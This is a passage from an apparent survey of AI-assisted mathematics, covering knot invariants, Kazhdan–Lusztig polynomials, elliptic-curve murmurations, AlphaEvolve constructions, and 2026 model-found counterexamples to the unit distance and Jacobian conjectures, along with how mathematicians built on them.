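the real part of λ divided by μ. It measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. For one knot with 12 crossings, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of −18.6. The knot's signature is −8, and twice the signature is −16. A straight-line fit to the slope alone predicted the signature with the same 78% accuracy as the original network, so the new concept captured everything that the network had learned about the signature.

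### A first guess that failed

The team first conjectured that the slope and twice the signature, σ, differ by at most an amount proportional to the knot's hyperbolic volume, plus a constant:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ vol + c₂.

Several large datasets supported the conjecture. The researchers then generated about 36,000 knots from repeated braid patterns to look for counterexamples, and found some.

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain why no multiple of a knot's volume can always bound the gap between its slope and twice its signature. When three strands of a knot run in the same direction, each full twist added to them lowers the slope by about 9 and twice the signature by about 8. The gap therefore grows by about 1 per twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

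The corrected theorem adds the injectivity radius, inj, which is small when the space around the knot contains very short loops. Attribution had ranked it among the next most important inputs. For some constant c and every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol · inj⁻³.

The constant must be at least 0.234, and the team thinks 0.3 may be enough. People found the proof by building a surface that has the knot as its edge and whose boundary closely follows the natural slope. They then applied an older theorem by Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland that calculates the signature from any surface with the knot as its edge.

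The theorem also applies beyond the original question. Topologists make new three-dimensional spaces by cutting out a tube around a knot and gluing it back differently. Nearly all these spaces are hyperbolic, and the theorem shows that the exceptions must occur near a value that the signature determines. For one well-known knot with signature −8, all the exceptions lie between 16 and 20.

Topologists can now calculate the natural slope of any hyperbolic knot and use the theorem without a network, which meets the definition of concept acquisition. The idea's origin is less clear. The mathematicians had suspected a connection, the network confirmed one, and attribution narrowed the search. But Google DeepMind (2021) credits the Oxford topologist Marc Lackenby with discovering the slope with that guidance. Others had defined similar quantities without linking them to the signature. Davies and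 colleagues were surprised that such a simple connection had gone unnoticed in a heavily studied field.

### Hypercubes in Bruhat intervals

The same team applied the method to Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which matter in representation theory, the study of symmetry through linear algebra. Each pair of permutations has such a polynomial and a Bruhat interval, a graph of the permutations between the two, with an edge for each swap of two items. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that this graph determines the polynomial, even without labels on the nodes and edges. For permutations of nine items the largest graph has 362,880 nodes, so mathematicians had little chance of developing an intuition by looking at examples.

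A network given only the unlabeled graph predicted the polynomial's coefficients with reasonable accuracy. The parts of the graph that most affected its predictions contained unusually many swaps involving the first or last item, although the input did not show which swap each edge represented. This pattern led the team to a way of splitting every interval into a hypercube (a cube generalized to any number of dimensions) and a smaller interval for permutations of one fewer item.

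*Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2021) proves a formula that computes the polynomial from one standard split of this kind. It also conjectures that any such split gives the right answer, which would settle the old conjecture for permutations. The new conjecture held in computer checks of about three million intervals and more than 130,000 larger ones. According to the paper, the usual calculation builds up through longer and longer permutations, whereas the new formula builds up through the number of items being permuted. This is a new method that people could apply without the network.

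### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. Its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are, and curves of rank 0 have only finitely many. Ranks are hard to compute, so number theorists count solutions modulo a prime p instead, meaning that the two sides only need to leave the same remainder when divided by p. They record

a_p = p + 1 − (number of solutions modulo p, plus one).

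The curve above has 16 solutions modulo 11, so a₁₁ = 12 − 17 = −5. A negative value means more solutions than expected.

In 2020 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver trained simple classifiers that accurately predicted the ranks of elliptic curves from lists of their a_p values, but they did not know why the classifiers worked so well. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), Lee gave the question to an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov. Pozdnyakov took all the curves in a database with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000. The conductor is a whole number built from the primes modulo which a curve becomes singular. He averaged a_p separately over the curves of rank 0 and those of rank 1, then plotted both averages against p. The plots formed two waves, which the group named murmurations after the movements of flocks of starlings.

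Number theorists expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions, and hence lower values of a_p. The waves cross instead. He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, give averages for conductors from 200 to 400:

| Prime p | Average a_p, even rank | Average a_p, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT computed more than a billion curves and found that the peaks and crossings also fall in the same relative places for much larger conductors, once the primes are rescaled to match. He asked Peter Sarnak and Michael Rubinstein, two leading number theorists, whether they knew an explanation, and they did not.

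Machine learning played a modest part. A standard statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most, without any information about rank, gives the primes weights that trace the same wave. More sophisticated neural networks mostly rediscovered a quantity that number theorists already used to estimate ranks. The decisive step was a person's choice of what to average, and luck helped. The database was sorted by conductor, and the pattern would have vanished in another order. Experts also usually rescale a_p to a standard size, which makes the waves less visible, but Pozdnyakov was inexperienced and did not rescale it.

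Experts at a 2023 workshop on murmurations remarked that people could have spotted the pattern in data from the 1950s, but nobody had looked. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) applies a stricter standard, the Birch Test, which a group of researchers proposed half-jokingly in 2023. To pass, an AI must make a discovery without human intervention, and the discovery must be interpretable and nontrivial. The paper concludes that no major conjecture raised by AI has passed, though murmurations easily meet the requirement of being nontrivial.

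Mathematicians soon proved results for related objects. In October 2023 Nina Zubrilina, then a doctoral student at Princeton, proved an exact formula for murmurations in modular forms, a large family of functions. Every elliptic curve over the rational numbers corresponds to a modular form, but the forms that come from these curves are only a small part of the family, so the formula does not settle the original case. In *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024), Alex Cowan derived a version for elliptic curves, assuming several famous conjectures. Will Sawin and Sutherland's *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) contains the first theorem for elliptic curves without such assumptions. The theorem orders the curves by the size of their coefficients and replaces the primes with numbers that have no small prime factors.

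In *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*, Kumar (2026) works out how narrow a range the sum can cover in a variant of that theorem that sums over all whole numbers. For curves of height up to X, the range can shrink almost as fast as X to the power −3/10. Sawin and Sutherland's full conjecture, which concerns primes, remains open. Kumar began the work as an undergraduate paper at Princeton and wrote it without AI, so at least one newcomer can extend the idea without its help.

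### Programs that search for better objects

Other systems search for a construction that beats the best one known. Their output is a complete result that a short calculation confirms, but what people can learn from it varies.

| Problem | Previous best | Machine's result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 5×5 matrices in binary arithmetic | 98 multiplications | 96 (AlphaTensor, 2022) | People reached 95 within days |
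| Cap set in eight dimensions | 496 points | 512 (FunSearch, 2023) | Researchers used a symmetry in a related program to improve their search |
| Multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 multiplications | 48 (AlphaEvolve, 2025) | People removed the need for complex numbers about a month later |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 592 spheres | 593 (AlphaEvolve, 2025) | Other AI agents reached 604 by May 2026 |

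The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. Removing even one multiplication matters because a method can be applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. A method that needs m multiplications for 4×4 matrices needs roughly n^(log₄ m) for n×n matrices. The exponent is 2.807 for 49 multiplications, 2.792 for 48 and 2.777 for 47.

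AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind developed from AlphaZero, treated the search for matrix multiplication methods as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple array, which corresponds to one multiplication, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a 47-move solution for 4×4 matrices, but only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0.

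Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat AlphaTensor's 5×5 result by transforming its algorithm until they could remove one multiplication. They soon developed such transformations into their own general search method, which they called flip graphs.

In FunSearch, a language model proposes changes to a short program, a computer runs the program and scores the result, and the best programs go back to the model for further changes. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts FunSearch among the first systems to obtain results on open problems with a language model. One such problem concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line, where each coordinate can take only three values. The card game Set is the four-dimensional case, and at most 20 of its 81 cards can lie on the table without containing a valid set.

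FunSearch outputs programs that people can read, so researchers could learn something from them. While studying a program that built a related object, the researchers noticed a symmetry they had not known about. They restricted the search to objects with that symmetry and found better ones. This is a small example of experts learning something general from a machine's construction.

AlphaEvolve extends the approach to longer programs and more kinds of problems, including algorithms that Google now runs in its infrastructure. Google's Gemini models write the changes to the programs. Google DeepMind (2025) tried it on more than 50 open problems and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

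In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner then applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. The rediscoveries are weak evidence of originality, because the answers may have been in the language models' training data. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours, and AlphaEvolve often devised different search strategies for different stages of the same problem. Georgiev and his colleagues stress that it suits problems where the aim is to build an object with a good numerical score, and that it is not a general problem solver.

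One improvement concerned Kakeya sets over finite fields, which contain a line in every direction. The goal is to make them as small as possible. Tao also studied AlphaEvolve's output on the closely related Nikodym sets and wrote a separate paper with better constructions. He credited the initial ideas to the output of AlphaEvolve and another Google system, but developed them into general proofs himself.

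The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch one central sphere without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, given as a list of coordinates with no obvious pattern. The previous record of 592 belonged to Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral candidate at Aalto University, who used highly symmetric arrangements, an approach other mathematicians can reuse. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, he also established bounds of 510 in dimension 10 and 1,932 in dimension 14. In late 2025 a different AI system found arrangements in other dimensions that did have a visible algebraic structure, and people used that structure to devise better ones.

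Few of these records have lasted, but the record on one of AlphaEvolve's best-known problems has been harder to beat. The task is to pack 26 circles into a unit square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible, and AlphaEvolve raised the total from 2.634 to 2.635. Cognizant (2026) reported in August that its own AI agent had matched the best known value but not beaten it.

### What mathematicians built on the ideas

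A record-setting construction may drop out of use once someone beats the record, but other people can adapt a concept and prove new theorems with it. The hypercube decomposition is an example. Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz, who were not on the original team, introduced a stricter version and used it in *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023) to prove the combinatorial invariance conjecture for one class of intervals. *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) defined "amazing" hypercube decompositions and reduced the problem for permutations to a question about graphs alone.

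*Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) calls the approach very promising. It also reports that, for permutations, a separate approach had proved the conjecture for all intervals of length up to 10.

Murmurations have led to a research program, with a workshop at Brown University and papers in leading journals. *Inventiones Mathematicae* published Zubrilina's formula in 2025. *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) describes similar patterns that researchers have found or proved in several other families of objects.

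Mathematicians who adopted a machine's hint did not always complete the proof themselves. *Special Matchings, Brenti's Conjecture, and the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture* (2026) described Lusztig and Dyer's Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture as still "widely open" in June 2026. In October OpenAI published a proof by an internal language model. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini have since proved a case of a stronger conjecture that remains open, in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (2026). They worked with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and credit the two models with suggesting one of the paper's theorems and its proof.

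## Two counterexamples from language models and what mathematicians took from them

In the knot and hypercube cases, neural networks pointed mathematicians to a pattern, and the mathematicians found the ideas and proofs. In 2026, language models supplied counterexamples to two famous conjectures. An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and work with Anthropic's Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July.

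### Why a square grid seemed best

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n if neighboring points are one unit apart, and more if the unit is instead a longer distance that occurs more often in the grid.

To find one, we can write the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. Its squared distance from the origin is a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi), so we can count the points at a given distance by factoring. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives four possible points at squared distance 65, and rotating these by quarter turns gives 16 in total. Multiplying the squared distance by another prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of points.

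However, the primes and the grid both have to get larger. Erdős's construction gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit pairs for some constant c, and the c/log log n term shrinks toward zero very slowly as n grows. He conjectured that for any δ > 0, every arrangement of n points has fewer than n^(1 + δ) unit pairs once n is large enough. The best upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortened proof of the new result, followed by a reflection from each of its nine authors. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, writes that Erdős always believed the conjecture and that most people's efforts probably went into proving it. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Timothy Gowers never thought of trying to disprove it. The conjecture would imply another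 of Erdős's conjectures, about how many different distances n points must determine, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had essentially proved. Gowers therefore expected the unit distance conjecture to be proved eventually too.

### Letting the degree grow

The numbers a + bi with rational a and b form a number field, an extension of the rational numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The degree of a number field is the number of rational coordinates each element needs, so this one has degree 2. Including √3 gives a field of degree 4, with elements a + bi + c√3 + di√3. Each field has its own version of the whole numbers, which can replace the grid in Erdős's construction.

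Terence Tao explains the effect with a rough count in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new. Suppose the field has degree D, and choose t ordinary primes of size about T that break into as many factors as possible in it. They produce about Dt factors, which form Dt/2 mirror-image pairs like 2 + i and 2 − i. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(Dt/2) numbers of the same length. A set large enough to use them has about n = T^(Dt/2) points, so each point has roughly

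2^(Dt/2) = n^(log 2 / log T)

partners at the chosen distance.

If D is fixed, n can grow only by using more primes. The supply of small primes is limited, so T grows too and the exponent falls toward zero, as it does for Erdős's grid. The OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and let D grow without limit, which keeps T, and therefore the exponent, constant.

The rough count ignores two losses. As the degree rises, a field's whole numbers can become sparser, and they no longer factor in only one way. The discriminant measures the first loss and the class number measures the second. Both can grow fast enough to cancel the gain, so the model used a Golod–Shafarevich tower, an infinite sequence of fields that limits both losses.

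The points must also lie in the plane. The whole numbers of a high-degree field form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the construction projects part of this lattice onto the plane by keeping only one complex coordinate of each point. Such a projection usually distorts lengths. The model chose fields in which a number that has length 1 in one complex coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so the unit steps still have length 1 in the plane.

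### Old ingredients and one new step

Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the proof in one attempt and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model's written reasoning includes the idea that enormous degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples" and not just an annoyance.

Mathematicians had used most of the argument's ingredients before. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument to find special numbers in a field, after a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely in every field. Others had used lattices from such towers to design codes and pack spheres, but those problems are high-dimensional from the start. The nine mathematicians identify letting the degree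 go to infinity as a novel part of the argument.

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* used several fixed primes, each once, so the model had to find a tower that kept enough primes split and the discriminant small. The theorem of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna would have made this balancing unnecessary. Will Sawin, a number theorist, read the proof and saw that a single prime is enough if raised to a high power. If a prime has two mirror-image factors, its kth power yields k + 1 different products, and a large k outweighs the losses. Alon and colleagues used the prime 101 in a proof that takes a few pages and, according to Victor Wang, requires only early graduate-level algebraic number theory.

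Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, then worked out how large the exponent could be. Sawin improved the argument mainly by allowing primes that split only partly, which makes much smaller primes available, and by replacing the class number with a smaller quantity. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, raised the exponent further with a randomized computer search over Sawin's parameters.

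| Number of unit pairs | Construction |
|---|---|
| n^(1 + c/log log n) | Erdős's grid |
| n^(1 + c/log log log n) | Fields built from many square roots, found with Anthropic's Claude Mythos |
| n^(1 + 6×10⁻³⁸) | Alon and colleagues, with one prime |
| n^1.014 | Sawin |
| n^1.0358 | Best known in early July 2026 |

Sawin also proved that this line of argument cannot reach an exponent above about 1.243, so it cannot close the gap to 4/3.

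The square-root construction came after OpenAI's and needs less number theory. Tao can easily imagine someone, human or AI, finding it first as a natural modification of Erdős's grid and then improving it with Golod–Shafarevich towers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic has another elementary version, with a proof on Reservoir, an index of Lean software. Alpöge's version refutes Erdős's precise bound from 1946 but does not gain a fixed power.

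### What the nine mathematicians thought

Arul Shankar, a number theorist, makes the clearest claim that the model was original, writing that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Shankar also calls the proof very "human". Some number theorists routinely fix a prime and vary the field, but letting the degree grow through a tower is much less common in problems whose dimension is fixed. Noga Alon, who had heard Erdős mention the problem many times, calls the solution an outstanding achievement and says the AI did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do.

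Daniel Litt, who checked the proof at OpenAI's request, found it clever and natural, and considered it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself. Wang points out that sequences of growing degree had already proved decisive in other fields and had precedents in combinatorics. Bloom was less surprised after learning that the result was a counterexample, and less still after seeing that it generalized Erdős's own construction. Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof teaches anything new about the problem. The proof shows that deep number theory bears on such questions, but it provides no new geometric tools.

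Melanie Matchett Wood is the most confident that people could have found the counterexample. She believes that experts like these nine would have succeeded if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on it as they spent studying the model's solution. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. Bloom likewise lists four unlikely conditions for a human discovery. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe in generalizing the grid to other fields, and know enough about towers of fields to finish.

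Of the nine, only Jacob Tsimerman describes having tried to build a counterexample. The attempt used fields of bounded degree and made no progress. Tsimerman had also thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. Sawin explains that every fixed field gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's grid, so someone trying one field after another would see no sign of progress. The bound improves only when the degree keeps growing while the primes stay bounded.

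Gowers tried to estimate how hard the discovery was by imagining the shortest series of hints that would lead an expert to the proof. The first would be "Look for a counterexample", which he considers surprisingly valuable. Generalizing the grid would lead an expert to other number fields, and Sawin suggested a further hint, to try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers concludes that the series was probably fairly short, and has a hunch that Guth and Katz's proof would have needed a much longer one. He still calls the result a milestone, and would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

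All these estimates come from people who had already seen the answer, and Tsimerman warns that readers are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. His own failed attempt, though brief, is better evidence than the others' reconstructions. It fits Wood's view that the ingredients were within reach, since he already had the idea but lacked the time and confidence to pursue it.

Wood and Wang also raise the question of credit. The model's paper did not properly cite closely related work, although the model's reasoning indicates that it probably drew on work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. A human author who omitted this work would probably not have known about it, but a language model trained on the literature is in some sense familiar with all of it.

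### Using the method on other problems

Mathematicians soon applied the method to other problems. Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, explains the principle to "the me-of-a-month-ago", who knew little algebraic number theory. The example is the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}, whose members have 26 different pairwise sums but only 25 differences. For lists of d numbers from the set, added and subtracted entry by entry, the counts become 26^d and 25^d, so the ratio of sums to differences grows as a fixed power of the number of lists.

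This trick was already familiar in additive combinatorics. The hard part is converting lists of d numbers back into single numbers on a line without losing the advantage. A field of high degree makes this possible, because each of its elements is a single number that also behaves like a long list of coordinates.

Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used this within weeks in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). The conjecture holds that no large set of numbers has both few different sums and few different products. For example, the numbers 1 to N have few sums but many products, while the powers of 2 have few products but many sums. They multiplied a set with few sums by a set with few products, both from a high-degree field, and obtained sets of N numbers with at most N^(2 − c) sums and N^(2 − c) products, for a fixed c > 0. The conjecture may still be true for ordinary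 integers, which were Erdős's main interest.

The four mathematicians credit the unit distance result with inspiring them to try number fields. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma, but the main ideas were almost entirely human. Their work is good evidence that they had acquired a concept, since they applied the idea correctly to a different problem and had to redesign the construction to do so. Two of the four, Bloom and Sawin, were also among the nine who had studied the original proof closely.

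In *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026), Cosmin Pohoata, who was not among the nine, applied the method to a conjecture about polynomials. Under the conjecture, expressions such as x + y + (x − y)² take nearly N² different values when x and y each range over N numbers. If Q is a product of primes, the related expression Q(x + y) + (x − y)² is a square modulo each of these primes, and only about half of all remainders are squares. In a field of degree D where the primes split completely, each prime imposes this restriction D times. The number of possible values falls by a factor that grows exponentially with D, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Pohoata calls increasing the number of primes "horizontal" amplification and increasing the degree "vertical" amplification, and Tao adopted both terms. According to *A combinatorial large sieve for Sidon sets, distances, and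 norm forms* (2026), the three counterexamples illustrate that high-degree fields can yield unexpectedly structured sets of real numbers.

By November the method had been applied in harmonic analysis. The local Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture is a proposed limit on how strongly certain waves can concentrate on a region, based on how much of the region any straight line can cross. *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (Cairo, Fenves and colleagues, 2026) disproved it for spheres and paraboloids. The proof starts from Hannah Cairo's earlier counterexample to a global version of the conjecture, multiplies its small advantage by taking many copies, and uses high-degree fields to bring the result back to the real line.

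Language models also contributed new ideas during this period. In *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem*, Pohoata (2026) considers n points in a unit square, each with a line through it, and asks how far the points can be kept from each other's lines. Pohoata planned to improve the known separation of about n^(−0.81) to n^(−0.8) by moving an existing construction into a high-degree field. GPT-5.6 Pro supplied the step that gave n^(−2/3), which matches the known upper limit.

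The construction needed a large set in which no two numbers differ by a nonzero square. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed numbers of trace zero. A number's trace is the sum of the number and its mirror images, so b√2 has trace b√2 + (−b√2) = 0. The difference of two numbers with trace zero also has trace zero, so it cannot be a nonzero square. In these fields a nonzero square always has positive trace, because it and all its mirror images are squares of real numbers. Pohoata credits this idea entirely to the model, and any mathematician could learn it from a paragraph.

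Sawin found serious obstacles to applying the method to two similar problems, distinct distances in the plane and unit distances in three dimensions. In both, the gain from each prime is much smaller, and the losses from the discriminant overwhelm it.

### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture is that a single polynomial map then reverses it everywhere. For example, in two variables, (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has determinant 1, and (x, y) → (x, y − x²) reverses it.

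According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Alpöge announced a counterexample in a casual post on X, on the weekend of the World Cup final. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The new point has the coordinates

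- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map has no inverse, because it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Ramos and colleagues verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle almost immediately.

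In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), written within days of the result, Tao concluded that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map. Its three polynomials have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18, and every coefficient except the constant term has to vanish. Tao counts 1,299 such conditions, although his formula gives 1,329, and compares them with the 120 free coefficients in one polynomial of degree seven. The three polynomials together have up to 360 coefficients, which is still far fewer than the number of conditions.

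### Digestion by factoring cubics

Tao also worked out why the map works, which he describes as an exercise for himself. He wanted to rebuild the example with little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as possible, so he treated three requirements separately. The map had to be reversible near every point, send several points to one, and have a domain equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

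He started by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one:

L = az + bw, Q = cz² + dzw + ew².

The product is a cubic polynomial. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as L while the other two make up Q, so multiplication sends three pairs to the same cubic. For the cubic (z − w)(z − 2w)(z − 3w), for example, L can be z − w, z − 2w, or z − 3w.

One can also double L and halve Q without changing the product. To remove this freedom, Tao required that

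a²e − abd + b²c = 1.

The left side, called the resultant, is zero exactly when L and Q have a root in common. Since it is 1, L's root always differs from Q's two roots. A small change to the pair moves L's root only slightly and keeps it separate from Q's, so near any given pair the cubic determines which root belongs to L. The map is therefore reversible near every point, even though it is three-to-one overall.

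The pairs that satisfy this condition form a four-dimensional space, which is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao reduced it to three dimensions by also setting the coefficient of z²w in the cubic to 1, so that ad + bc = 1. When a is not zero, the two equations determine d and e from a, b and c. When a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b = c = 1, and d and e are free. Each value of a thus gives an ordinary plane, and Tao found polynomial coordinates that join these planes into ordinary three-dimensional space. In these coordinates, the multiplication map is essentially the map that Alpöge had announced.

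The choice of slice still puzzled Tao. Up to symmetry there are three kinds of slice, depending on whether a certain cubic associated with the slice has three different roots, two equal roots or three equal roots. The construction works only in the case with two equal roots. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle".

### What others built from the map

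*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that Alpöge refuted the conjecture on July 19, Gallagher produced an infinite family of counterexamples the next day, and Speyer gave a geometric explanation on July 23. In Speyer's explanation, the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. One image point can come from several starting points, much as a point outside a circle lies on two of its tangent lines. Gao extended this mechanism to every dimension above two, with maps that send arbitrarily many points to a typical image point, and worked out five of them explicitly.

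Huq-Kuruvilla (2026), in *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture*, adapted the map to arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The original does not work there because its determinant of −2 becomes zero, but a modified version refutes a related conjecture. Arno van den Essen, who had published a book on the Jacobian conjecture in 2000, asked how one could have found the map. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives a simple way to find a counterexample. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, use simple properties to explain which products of variables occur in the map, but they do not explain its coefficients.

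The two-dimensional case is still open. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) derives properties that any counterexample must have, including a two-dimensional one, if one exists.

### A method and an object

Mathematicians took a method from the unit distance proof. Its actual point sets are of little interest, but later papers used the idea of growing degree to build quite different objects, and the method spread from geometry to arithmetic and harmonic analysis. The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines, and people had to supply the method afterwards. So far its influence has mostly stayed within the Jacobian conjecture and its variants.

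This difference affects who gets credit for the concept. The OpenAI model wrote down the idea of growing degree before any of the mathematicians who later used it had made it work. In the Jacobian case, people produced the explanations in terms of cubics and tangent lines. Tao's count suggests that some structure guided the search for the map, but Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues note that the AI didn't explain its answer. The later work therefore shows that mathematicians understood the map, but not that they learned Fable's method for finding it.

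Mathematicians sometimes use AI to digest a proof, too. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian example and confirm several calculations, and AI tools gave him first summaries of the unit distance arguments and explained basic number theory. A mathematician who learns an idea this way may still be able to use it alone afterwards, but a digested proof is not enough to show that. The sum-product paper is better evidence because it puts the idea to a new use and states which small part came from a model.

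## Other proofs and algorithms of 2026 and who has built on them

Mathematicians could spend weeks on each of the unit distance proof and the Jacobian map, but by autumn results of that size were arriving faster than anyone could read them. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Lance Fortnow, who studies the limits of efficient computation, wrote the next day in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried, so it must have tried more than 3,700.

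### Measuring uptake

The best sign that experts have learned an idea is a paper that uses it on a different problem, as Pohoata and others did with high-degree number fields. A simplified proof of the same theorem shows that someone understands the argument, but not that the idea is useful elsewhere. Seminars and reading groups show interest. Citation counts combine all of these with passing mentions.

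In late October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, and others quickly took up the result. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. The exponent of OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n.

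According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the algorithm also gives a faster way to simulate computations that are allowed to guess. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the original proof. The simpler proofs are good evidence of understanding. Subercaseaux's observation is a new consequence, though it is close to the original result.

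If the hidden constant were 1, a problem would need more than 65,536 variables before the new algorithm was reliably faster than trying every choice. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the method behind today's practical solvers.

Counts of follow-up work can overstate or understate the value of a proof's ideas. A famous problem attracts papers whatever the quality of the idea that solved it, so a fair comparison would match an AI proof with a human proof of an equally famous problem, counting follow-up work over the same length of time after each appeared. In a crowded field, a strong result can get too little attention. In November Yupan Liu used AI to help prove QIP(2) = PSPACE, a theorem about quantum proof systems. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that it would have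 been one of the top results of 2025 in complexity theory, yet he had to remind himself that it had happened.

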